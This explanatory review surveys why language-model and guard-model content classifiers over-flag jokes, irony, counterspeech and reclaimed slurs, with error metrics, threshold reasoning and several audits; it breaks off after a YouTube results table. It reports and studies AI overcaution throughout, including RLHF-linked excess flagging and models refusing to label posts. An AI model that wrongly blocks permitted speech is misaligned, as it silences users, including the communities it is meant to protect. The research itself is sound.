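# Over-restriction in language-model classifiers of offensive content, and the effect of telling them what is permitted

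## How language models judge offensive content and how their errors are counted

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages may stay on an online service. Platforms write rules about what users may say, and people and software apply them. For years this software was mostly keyword filters and small classifiers trained on human-labelled comments. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now taking over much of this work. Perspective API, a widely used older tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, will stop running after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms replacing it with language models.

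A classifier of offensive content can miss an insult, or it can flag something that the policy, or the people who set the reference labels, would allow. This second error is called over-flagging, or over-restriction, and it often affects jokes, irony and the way members of a group talk among themselves. Two possible remedies are to show the model labelled examples and to tell it in writing what the rules permit. Whether either works depends on what the model reads, what it returns, and who decides whether an answer is wrong.

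### Three designs

The most flexible design gives a general-purpose language model a policy prompt, meaning the written moderation rules together with the content it must judge. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, contrast this with the older pipeline, in which annotators labelled items under a set of guidelines and a model then learned from the labels. A rule change in that pipeline could call for fresh labels and retraining. With a policy prompt, the operator edits a paragraph. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, write the input as an instruction, a policy and the content, joined end to end. A minimal version might look like this:

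```
INSTRUCTION: Decide whether the post breaks the rule below.
Answer 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

PROHIBITED: Insults or contempt aimed at people because of
their race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability.

[slot A: permitted-content definition]

[slot B: few-shot examples]

POST: (text of the post)
ANSWER:
```

With both slots empty, the prompt describes only what is forbidden. Slot A is for a statement of what is permitted, such as "Allowed: teasing between friends, and quoting an insult in order to criticise it." Slot B is for a few short posts with their labels; including such examples is called few-shot prompting. A post labelled 0 is a permitted example. It is also a boundary example if its topic and wording resemble those of offensive posts, as in a harmless joke containing a slur. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a downloadable model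 that follows whatever policy the operator supplies, recommends a template with room for both the statement and the labelled posts.

Small changes in a policy's wording can change a model's verdicts in ways nobody intends. Palla and colleagues worked with moderators from a music platform to label 2,115 pieces of text, mostly requests for playlists, and had GPT-4o-mini sort them under several versions of one policy. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version reached almost the same average accuracy, 0.7890 and 0.7897, but produced different verdicts on some of the same items. So if adding a sentence about permitted jokes changes a few verdicts, the meaning of the sentence may not be the cause. Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argues more broadly that a prompt alone cannot fully control what a model does.

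A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Many are modelled on Llama Guard. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) further trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses, which Meta's in-house testers had labelled under six harm categories. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the codes of the violated categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen categories for Llama Guard 3, from violent crimes (S1) to the abuse of code interpreters (S14), with hate at S10. Meta built these models to check conversations between people and chatbots, so social media posts differ somewhat from the content they were designed to judge.

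Some models have a more fixed list of harms than others. Llama Guard's category list is in the prompt, where an operator can rewrite it. In the original layout, each category had a "should not" list and a "can" list, so the prompt included a place to define permitted content from the start. Inan and colleagues trained the model to follow the list by deleting the violated category from the prompt in some training items and changing the correct answer to "safe".

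An experiment in *LPG* (2026) suggests that a model with specialised training can still apply a built-in idea of harm instead of the policy it is given. The experimenters took items that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made the items permissible. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36%. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a version of Llama Guard. Even with the full policy of the social network Bluesky in its prompt, it did worse than the general model from which Meta had derived it. Telling a model what is allowed can only help if its verdict depends on the written policy.

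The remaining design is a scoring service, where the operator sends a text and receives numbers. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a service that returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including hate and harassment. OpenAI sets the category definitions, and the operator decides what to do with the scores. Perspective works the same way. Its main score is for toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness or disrespect that would probably make someone leave a discussion.

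The operator chooses a threshold to turn such a score into a decision. The comment software in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* uses 0.8 by default. If a comment scores higher, the software warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite it. If the new version also scores too high, it goes to a human moderator. Chance and Chang use a threshold of 0.7 on Perspective's separate score for attacks on identity. A threshold can become outdated, and OpenAI warns that policies relying on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

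The designs overlap a good deal. Google's ShieldGemma is a guard model that reads a written policy and returns a probability of violation. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes another guard model, which takes a plain-language question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and returns a score. Llama Guard gives a one-word answer, but an operator can also get a score from it by reading the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first word. Much of what follows about thresholds therefore also applies to systems that don't show their users a score.

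### Counting errors

Call an offensive post a positive and a harmless one a negative. A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags. A false negative is an offensive post that it leaves alone. The usual measures are ratios of counts:

- False positive rate = false positives / all harmless posts
- Recall = correctly flagged posts / all offensive posts
- Precision = correctly flagged posts / all flagged posts
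- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low.

The false positive rate and precision both describe over-flagging, but they can give very different impressions of the same classifier. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 200 are offensive, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The classifier would correctly flag 180 offensive posts and wrongly flag 490 inoffensive ones, so its precision would be about 27%.

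| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of offensive posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a sample of 10,000 posts, 200 of them offensive, it flags 670 posts, of which 180 are offensive. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are offensive, is therefore 27%. Precision is low because the base rate of offensive posts is only 2%, so the 490 harmless posts it flags outnumber the 180 offensive ones. Halving the false positive rate to 2.5% would reduce the wrong flags to 245 and raise precision to 42%. On a test set with 5,000 offensive and 5,000 harmless posts, the original classifier would have a precision of about 95% with no change in its behaviour.

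High precision on a test set made up mostly of violations can hide severe over-flagging of harmless material that resembles a violation. Majumdar and colleagues tested models on a random sample of Bluesky posts (2.7% unsafe) and on posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled (83.7% unsafe). The open model Gemma 4 had a precision of 0.42 on the random posts and 0.87 on the labelled ones. Yet their figures imply that it flagged roughly three quarters of the harmless posts in the labelled set and only about 3% of those in the random sample. The harmless posts in the labelled set had already drawn a label from Bluesky's system, so many were presumably hard cases.

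Cohen's kappa answers a different question: how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share to expect from chance, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two annotators each flag 10 of 100 posts and 5 of those flags overlap, they agree on 90 posts. Flagging 10% at random would produce 82% agreement on average, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. The two human labellers in the Bluesky study reached 0.813. Researchers also use kappa to compare a model's labels with people's.

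### Thresholds, costs and separation

Where should an operator put the threshold? Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the answer from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a post is a violation, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the post then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost(FP), because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × cost(FN). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

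p > cost(FP) / (cost(FP) + cost(FN)).

If missing an insult and wrongly removing a joke are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a post is 0.5. It falls to 0.2 if missing the insult is four times as bad, and rises to 0.8 if removing the joke is four times as bad. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. A platform that considers missed abuse much worse than wrongful removal will likewise take down posts that it believes are probably fine. Some over-flagging therefore results from how the platform weighs the two errors, and would remain even if the model interpreted every joke correctly.

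The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of posts that score 0.7 should be violations. Language models do not reliably produce them. Liu and colleagues found that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, its scores bunch up near 0 and 1, because the reasoning has usually already determined the label. Moving the threshold then changes few classifications over most of its range. Liu and colleagues spread the scores out by averaging over several sampled chains of reasoning, and they set the threshold on a separate set of labelled posts.

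Moving a threshold is a limited remedy for over-restriction. In a hypothetical example, a classifier with a threshold of 0.50 scores a harmless joke at 0.62 and two insults at 0.71 and 0.60, so it flags all three. A change to the prompt then lowers every score by 0.15. The joke falls to 0.47 and is no longer flagged, but the insults fall to 0.56 and 0.45, so the classifier misses one of them. This is a threshold shift, in which the classifier flags less content, both harmful and harmless. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would have had the same effect. No threshold gets all three right, because the joke scores between the two insults.

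Better separation means that the scores of harmful and harmless items move further apart. If the joke's score fell to 0.35 and the insults' scores stayed the same, the old threshold of 0.50 would sort all three correctly. Saying that permitted examples or a definition of permitted content help a model understand jokes implies that they improve separation. A drop in false positives does not establish this, because an instruction to be lenient might cause the same drop and let more abuse through.

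F1 alone also cannot show whether a classifier has reduced false positives without missing more insults. In the example of 10,000 posts, the original classifier has an F1 of 0.41, and halving its false positive rate at unchanged recall raises F1 to 0.58. If a stricter threshold instead cut the false positive rate to 2% and recall to 80%, F1 would also be 0.58, but the classifier would miss twice as many insults as before. A useful experiment therefore reports both recall and the false positive rate, before and after the change.

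Where scores are available, a researcher can also compare classifiers across all thresholds at once, often by the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area of 0.790 for hate and 0.832 for harassment. Subtracting the same amount from every score does not change the area, because the posts stay in the same order.

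### Whose label counts as correct

All of these measures compare the classifier's output with a reference label. That label may come from the policy, as in the process Liu and colleagues describe, where policy makers label a few hundred representative items to define the standard and expert reviewers then learn to apply it. It may come from annotators whom a company or laboratory hires or appoints, like the testers who labelled Llama Guard's data. It may also come from the community concerned. Chance and Chang use a corpus of 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the group.

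These sources can disagree about a single post. A gay man might greet his friends with a reclaimed slur, a word that members of the targeted group use to express pride, affection or belonging. The 2023 guidelines for Llama Guard list statements that contain slurs under violence and hate, so flagging the post arguably follows the policy. Annotators from the community might well call the same flag a false positive. Hired annotators could decide either way. Research that Jigsaw lists on its site found that raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled toxicity in comments about identity. A high kappa does not remove the problem, because annotators who make the same mistakes also agree with each other.

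The choice of reference matters especially in experiments that add permissions to a policy. If the policy defines the correct answer, a new sentence that allows reclaimed slurs changes that answer and may also change the model's. The experimenter has to hold the reference labels fixed to learn whether the sentence improved the model's judgement.

Converting a system's output to the reference labels can also create apparent errors. Llama Guard 3 does not report whether a slur is reclaimed or derogatory, so Chance and Chang counted every "unsafe" verdict as a judgement of "derogatory". This would include a verdict on a post that the model flagged for its sexual content.

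A flag is a classifier's verdict on a text, while a refusal is a chatbot declining to do what a user asked. A system can be overcautious in one respect and relaxed in the other. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, separately judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. OpenAI notes that a refusal may itself trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. When a general model acts as the classifier, it may also refuse to label an ugly post. Counting the missing label as a flag inflates the false positive rate, while dropping the post removes what may be one of the hardest cases from the test.

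## Why jokes, irony and in-group speech are misread

Some apparent over-flagging comes from refusals and disputed reference labels. In the remaining cases, the classifier misjudged the post. Researchers have proposed several causes for these errors, which need different remedies, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Facts that the text leaves out

Someone posts a photo of an empty cake tin, and a friend replies, "You absolute monster." The reply is affectionate, but the same words under a stranger's wedding photo would be an insult. A classifier that receives only the reply cannot tell these cases apart, because the meaning depends on who wrote the words, to whom, and in reply to what.

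The meaning of in-group speech depends especially on who is speaking. Two retired women may greet each other as "old crones" and resent the phrase from anyone else. The annotation instructions in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) call this use of slurs "insular reclamation", which expresses camaraderie among members of a group while treating the word as unacceptable for general use. Chance and Chang had community members judge such posts on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, which was information missing from the text.

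Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Cats are lazy" uses the word "cats", while "'Cats' has four letters" mentions it. A person who writes "My uncle says women can't drive, and he's wrong" mentions an insult without making it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models can distinguish the two in counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful or false claims and often repeat part of them. GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20% of the replies to hateful statements, and it flagged 8.9% of such replies as hate speech.

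GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies to hate and misinformation in which it had mistaken mention for use, against 4.5% of those it had read correctly. The misreading may have caused the extra flags, although some replies may simply be hard in both respects. Quotation marks, the usual sign of a mention, did not reduce flagging. GPT-4 flagged two of the seven replies to hate that contained them and six of the 83 that did not. Those numbers are tiny, but the replies to misinformation showed the same pattern. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to quote harsher language.

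Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson applied the distinction to irony in *Irony and the Use–Mention Distinction* (1981). Suppose a woman repairs a colleague's laptop and then posts, "Careful, women can't do computers." On Sperber and Wilson's account, she echoes a view that she attributes to other people and shows her scorn for it. On the rival account in Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig's *On the Pretense Theory of Irony* (1984), she pretends to be a foolish person who would say this in earnest to listeners who would believe it, and she expects her real audience to see through the act. On either account, readers must recognise that she doesn't hold the view herself. They can't tell this from the sentence alone, which reads as an ordinary stereotype to anyone who doesn't know about the repair.

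Sometimes the available text supports two opposite readings. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) describes a comment under a German political party's TikTok video. The commenter wrote that we take people as they are, not as they should be, and added the word *Leitkultur*, a term for a national culture to which immigrants should adapt, and an emoji that signals sarcasm. The sarcasm could be aimed at the demand for adaptation or at the tolerant sentence before it. Classifiers trained on human labels and classifiers trained on labels from two different models all chose the same wrong reading, each with a confidence of about 0.9.

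Sarcasm can also carry real contempt, so recognising irony would not be enough. Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025) note in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness* that sarcasm and veiled hate speech share the same indirect phrasing. When they trained a small classifier on sarcasm before hate speech, its precision on veiled hate rose but its recall fell.

### Words and topics as shortcuts

Models also flag harmless posts that readers can understand without any background. For example, a model that has mostly seen "savage" in insults may have learned a shortcut, treating the word itself as a sign of offence, and so flag "My gran is a savage at Scrabble".

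Even the pronoun "you" can lead a model to flag a non-toxic comment. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater, checked against the others, flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku called a recommendation to read an "awesome article" toxic, but not when "you" was replaced with "they".

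Insults often address their target, so the word "you" carries some information. The models give it too much weight, and a stricter threshold does not fix this. Yue also set the threshold of each of seven models so that it flagged only as many comments as the crowd did, and every model still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. Friends who tease each other say "you" a lot, so their messages are probably among those wrongly flagged.

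More context does not always help. In the same study, Haiku flagged more replies deeper in a thread because those replies address someone more often, but the crowd's labels did not increase in the same way. When Haiku could also see the comment being answered, the false increase among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of depth.

The names of groups can have a similar effect. In a set of replies collected by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of those opposing hatred of Jewish people, but only 1.2% of those opposing hatred of women. Differences in the hateful remarks that the replies quoted may explain part of that gap.

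How much over-flagging comes from openly offensive words? Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, took about 78,000 comments that human annotators had considered harmless. The comments came from three collections: IsHate, SBIC and Civil Comments. GPT-4o-mini sorted them by whether they contained an insult, slur or profanity, and GPT-4o then judged each comment toxic or not. The counts give these rates:

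| Collection | False positive rate, with offensive term | False positive rate, without | Share of false positives without a term |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| SBIC | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 6% | 70% |
| All three | 50% | 7% | 42% |

Harmless comments were far more likely to be wrongly flagged if they contained an offensive term. But those without one outnumbered those with one by more than five to one, and Wang and colleagues estimate that they still produced roughly half of the errors. That share changed when GPT-4o instead rated toxicity from 1 to 5. It was 24% if only ratings of 4 and 5 counted as flags, and 54% if a 3 counted too. Ten other models, from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo, also flagged harmless comments more often when they contained offensive terms.

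Asking models to explain these errors produced little except stock phrases about belittling or mocking people. Wang and colleagues therefore tried an indirect method on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B. They took false positives of fewer than ten words, none with an offensive term, and asked each model who had most likely written the comment and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo imagined someone in a heated online debate. The experimenters then measured whether the imagined scenario was closer to a given topic than the comment itself had been:

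- gap = similarity(topic, scenario) − similarity(topic, comment)
- amplification = share of positive gaps − share of negative gaps
- contrast = amplification in false positives − amplification in correctly cleared comments

Suppose the scenario moves towards politics for 80% of the wrongly flagged comments and 60% of the correctly cleared ones, and away from it for the rest. The amplifications are 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2) and 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4), so the contrast is 0.4. A positive contrast means that a model reads the topic into comments more often when it wrongly flags them than when it correctly clears them.

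Debate, conspiracy and politics had strong positive contrasts in all three models, while the contrasts for racial groups were mostly near zero. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer errors than the other two models but had the strongest contrasts on those three topics. By this account, a line such as "This debate has lasted longer than my marriage" could be wrongly flagged as offensive because a model may treat it as part of a political quarrel.

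The scenarios are suggestive, but they don't show how a model reached its verdict. A model writes each scenario in answer to a separate question, and Wang and colleagues decline to treat it as a record of the model's reasoning. They also drew most of the topics from the scenarios for false positives, which favours positive contrasts. Some of the supposedly harmless comments look rude. One published example calls hunters "knuckle dragging", though GPT-4o-mini found no offensive term in it.

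A more direct test put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 0.98% of them when the introduction was "In a discussion about something, someone commented", and 2.14% when it attributed the comment to a Republican in a discussion about politics. The same change raised the rate from 5.56% to 6.62% for Llama and from 0.60% to 0.76% for GPT-4. Framing affects verdicts, but no introduction added more than 1.2 percentage points. Because the introductions changed both the speaker and the topic, the experiment can't separate their effects. Topic associations probably explain only a modest part of the false positives that contain no offensive term.

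### Labels inherited from another model

Many platforms and researchers use a large model to label thousands of posts and then train a small, cheap classifier on the results. The small classifier can learn any shortcut the large model relies on. If the large model marks jokes like "The queue at the border was so long that my sandwich got residency" as hostile to immigrants often enough, the small classifier will learn that the word "border" signals hostility.

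Hakimi and colleagues looked for this effect in comments on the TikTok accounts of six German parties. They selected 25,974 comments about immigration, had GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 label them, and paid six crowdworkers to label 5,000 of them. Every labeller judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. The researchers then trained four small language models on each set of labels and tested the models against majority human judgements.

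Both large models over-flagged comments about border control. Human annotators labelled 51 of these comments and marked 33% as anti-immigrant, whereas GPT-5.2 marked 82% of the same comments and Qwen marked 88%. Classifiers trained on the models' labels also over-flagged the topic. Border control made up about 1% of the test set, but its share of false positives was 5.1 times as large when the training labels came from GPT-5.2, 4.1 times when they came from Qwen and 2.4 times when they came from people. Model labels therefore increased the concentration of false positives in this topic but did not cause all of it.

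This finding rests on about 11 test comments, and removing them changed the overall score (F1 averaged over the two classes) by at most 0.004. The human labels used as the reference were also unreliable here, since pairs of annotators agreed only 61% of the time on border-control comments. Three of the four small models did better with the full set of GPT-5.2 labels than with the smaller set of human ones, with about the same balance of false positives to false negatives. Classifiers trained on Qwen's labels had a higher ratio of false positives to false negatives. Inherited bias is therefore real in this case, but it is confined to a narrow set of comments and depends on which model does the labelling.

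Errors by classifiers trained on Qwen's labels may be harder to notice than errors by those trained on human labels. The Qwen-trained classifiers made 21% to 39% of their errors with a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% for the human-trained ones. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would therefore miss more of the Qwen-trained classifiers' errors.

An independent expert who relabelled 120 of the comments disagreed with Qwen on 29. In 26 of these, Qwen had flagged a comment that the expert would have allowed. According to the expert's notes, Qwen sometimes found a reference to immigrants in a comment whose meaning was unclear without the video, and sometimes treated criticism of immigration policy as contempt for immigrants. A small classifier can therefore inherit errors that began with missing context or a misunderstood rule.

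### Safety training

A model might correctly classify "I'm going to kill my brother for finishing the series without me" as a joke and still flag it, because even a very small chance of a real threat exceeds its threshold for flagging. Developers train chatbots to avoid harmful answers, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. If this training makes a model cautious in conversation, it might also lower the model's threshold for flagging when it judges content.

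Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025), in *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*, compared two models trained with RLHF, Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5, with two that had only learned to follow instructions from sets of worked tasks, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML. For each dataset they calculated

bias = (number flagged − number really abusive) / number really abusive.

On average across four datasets, Llama 2-Chat flagged 139% more posts than it should have and GPT-3.5 flagged 21% more, while Flan-T5 flagged 24% fewer and OPT-IML 12% fewer. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that RLHF caused the difference.

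The averages make the case look stronger than it is. Llama 2-Chat's bias was 508% on Civil Comments but between 2% and 29% on the other three datasets. OPT-IML, which was not trained with RLHF, also flagged more than twice as many Civil Comments posts as it should have. The four models also differ in size, design and training data, any of which could explain part of the gap.

In one comparison within the GPT-3.5 family, however, Gligorić and colleagues found that the chat model, which had RLHF, was more lenient than a version they describe as having had no RLHF. The version without RLHF wrongly flagged 25.6% of the counterspeech, against 11.1% for the chat model, and missed less real hate speech.

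All of these models are old, but recent ones can still be strict. In Yue's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of comments, while the crowd considered 7.6% toxic. Excessive caution could explain the gap, but a broader definition of "toxic" could explain it equally well. A clean test would give the same posts to one model before and after safety training. Until someone does this with current models, safety training remains a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weak and conflicting.

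### What the explanations predict about remedies

Labelled examples and written permissions should work best where a model has misunderstood the rule. A model that treats every quoted insult as an insult can learn from a few examples that quoting one to criticise it is allowed. When Gligorić and colleagues added examples of language being used and language being mentioned to the prompt, GPT-4's false positive rate on replies to hate fell from 8.9% to 5.0%, with almost no loss of recall.

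Splitting the rule into separate questions can also help. In Hakimi and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition when asked whether they were anti-immigrant. With the two-question prompt it flagged 34%, almost exactly the human rate. The same change made no difference for comments about border control, so some associations persist even with a clearer rule.

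If a model flags posts because of single words, boundary examples seem more promising than ordinary harmless posts. The Scrabble joke shows that "savage" can be harmless, whereas a permitted post about gardening does not. If the model is too cautious in general, telling it how common abuse is might be enough. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2-Chat. When the prompt gave the proportions as percentages, the average excess of flags fell from 139% to 82%, and overall performance improved slightly. When the prompt described them in words, the model flagged too few posts, and its F1 for abusive posts dropped from 53 to 43.

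A permitted example can teach a model that teasing between friends is allowed, but it doesn't reveal who wrote "You absolute monster" or whether the writer and recipient are friends. The example might make the model classify more posts as friendly teasing, and it would then clear some real insults along with the jokes. To separate the two more accurately, the model needs information from outside the post, such as the earlier messages or the relationship between the accounts, and has to use it well.

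## Tests of moderation systems on jokes, irony and other harmless speech

Researchers audit working systems to measure how often they make these mistakes. They send a system posts that people have already labelled, leave its prompt and settings unchanged, and count the errors. An audit can show which kinds of harmless speech a system flags most, but it provides much less evidence about why the errors happen. Its error rates also depend heavily on which posts the researchers chose.

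### Paired sentences

HateCheck (Röttger and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for many later audits. It uses short sentences that each test one ability, and it pairs harmless sentences with similarly worded hateful ones. "Damn those immigrants" and "damn this traffic" would make such a pair, since a system that flags both is reacting to the swear word. HateCheck also tests counterspeech, negation and reclaimed slurs. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective did better than the research models of the time but still had trouble with all three.

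A failure is easy to interpret because the sentences in a pair differ so little. But sentences written for a test lack the context of a real conversation, such as the surrounding thread or a running joke. Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, criticises HateCheck for using short, isolated snippets that leave out the layered exchanges common under YouTube videos.

### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues audited five moderation services that companies offer to platforms: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. Between March and August 2024, they sent these services more than five million queries, using texts from four collections that they balanced between hateful and harmless items. Civil Comments has fairly long comments from news sites, and HateXplain has short posts with explicit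 hate. SBIC focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen is mostly machine-written statements about minority groups, and its hateful items often contain no slur.

The first figure in each cell is the share of harmless items the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful items it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
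| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

OpenAI's 33% on ToxiGen is probably a misprint, because the accuracy published beside it (70.3%) implies a miss rate of about 54%.

A service's false positive rate varies with the dataset. Perspective flagged 1% of the harmless items in ToxiGen and 42% of those in HateXplain. Some of the HateXplain items may be rude without being hateful. Words such as "coward" and "loser" were among those that got harmless posts flagged, and a service that looks for insults has some reason to flag them.

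Thresholds explain part of the pattern. Hartmann and colleagues also calculated, for each service, the chance that a random hateful item scores higher than a random harmless one. For Perspective on ToxiGen this was 83%, even though it missed three quarters of the hateful items, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of them but produced some false positives. For Google on HateXplain it was 52%, little better than chance, so no threshold would have separated hateful items from harmless ones well.

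Two of the researchers read 928 wrongly flagged items from HateXplain and ToxiGen, along with an estimate of how much each word had contributed to the score, and assigned codes to them. Neutral mentions of a group and descriptions of hateful events or topics together made up between 22% (Perspective) and 53% (Google) of the codes. Slurs used without hate made up 5% to 23%, depending on the service, and dialect made up 1% to 7%. Ordinary profanity made up only 2% to 6%, so a list of swear words would be a poor guide to what these services over-flag.

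The coding scheme has no category for harmless jokes. A joke containing a slur would probably have been coded as a slur, since that code covers exaggerated use. The coders judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful, contrary to the original labels, and were unsure about roughly as many more.

A classifier may make more errors on posts about one group because those posts are harder to judge, rather than because they name the group. To test the effect of the name itself, Hartmann and colleagues also swapped single words, as in "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great", across 25,738 artificial pairs and 9,190 pairs made from real posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" scored on average 0.24 higher than its counterpart, while "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher. These comparisons are much better evidence of a cause, but they cover only the words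 that were swapped, and the method cannot test irony because changing a single noun does not make a sincere sentence ironic.

These services have changed since 2024, but a newer test, on a different task, found them little better. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined posts about otome games, which are romance games made mainly for women. On Reddit, only 25% of the posts that Perspective flagged were toxic, and it caught 39% of the toxic posts. For OpenAI's service, in a later version than the one Hartmann and colleagues tested, the figures were 17% and 6%. For a detector built on the language model DeepSeek-V3, they were 74% and 57%. This detector wrongly flagged fewer posts and also missed fewer toxic ones, which a threshold shift could not have achieved.

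### Film plots and writing about identity

Companies also use moderation systems to check what chatbots write, including fiction. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested Perspective, the Google and OpenAI services, Llama Guard, and Claude with a moderation prompt from Anthropic. It used four collections of comments and other short texts, and three of longer material, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. A summary counted as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, or the episode TV-14 or lower.

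Claude flagged about 60% of the harmless short texts but only 8% of the harmless longer ones. OpenAI's service flagged 20% and 3%, and Llama Guard 20% and 6%. To compare groups, Proebsting and colleagues divided the false positive rate for texts related to a group by the rate for the whole collection:

suppression = false positive rate for the group / overall false positive rate.

A value of 2 means that a system wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as usual. The highest values on the longer material were for texts about men, at 5.05 for OpenAI's service and 2.96 for Claude, which flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts about men. Every system wrongly flagged texts about non-Christian religions more often, or gave them higher scores, even after a statistical adjustment for length and for the presence of slang or slurs.

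The result for men probably reflects the content of the plots, since men may appear in more summaries with gunfights. In one of the short-text collections, where the phrases differ only in an identity term, OpenAI's service had a suppression value of 0 for men and 3.59 for LGBT people. The word "gay" therefore seems to raise the risk of a flag by itself.

Proebsting and colleagues then read 50 false positives per system from each kind of material. Politics came up in 42 of the 50 short texts flagged by OpenAI's system, 35 of Claude's and 26 of Llama Guard's, which fits the topic associations that Wang and colleagues reported. In the longer material, violence was the most common theme for four of the five systems, with 24 to 32 cases each. For the fifth system, Llama Guard, 34 of the 50 texts fitted none of the coders' categories, and many of these looked benign.

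Whether flagging a shooting in a PG-13 story is an error depends on the standard used. The film board considers the story suitable for teenagers, but the provider may have defined its violence category to include it. The audit counted only errors on harmless text, so it does not measure what share of harmful text any of the systems caught.

### Exaggeration and memes on YouTube

Muminovic tested general-purpose language models on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos about gaming, lifestyle, food and music. Two reviewers labelled 1,334 comments harmful and 3,746 not harmful, agreeing on 91% before they discussed the rest. Each model received the same short prompt, which asked whether the comment contained cyberbullying, harassment or harmful language but did not define these terms.

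| Model | False positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 0.887 | 0.841 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.5% | 0.767 | 0.875 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.2% | 0.920 | 0.720 |

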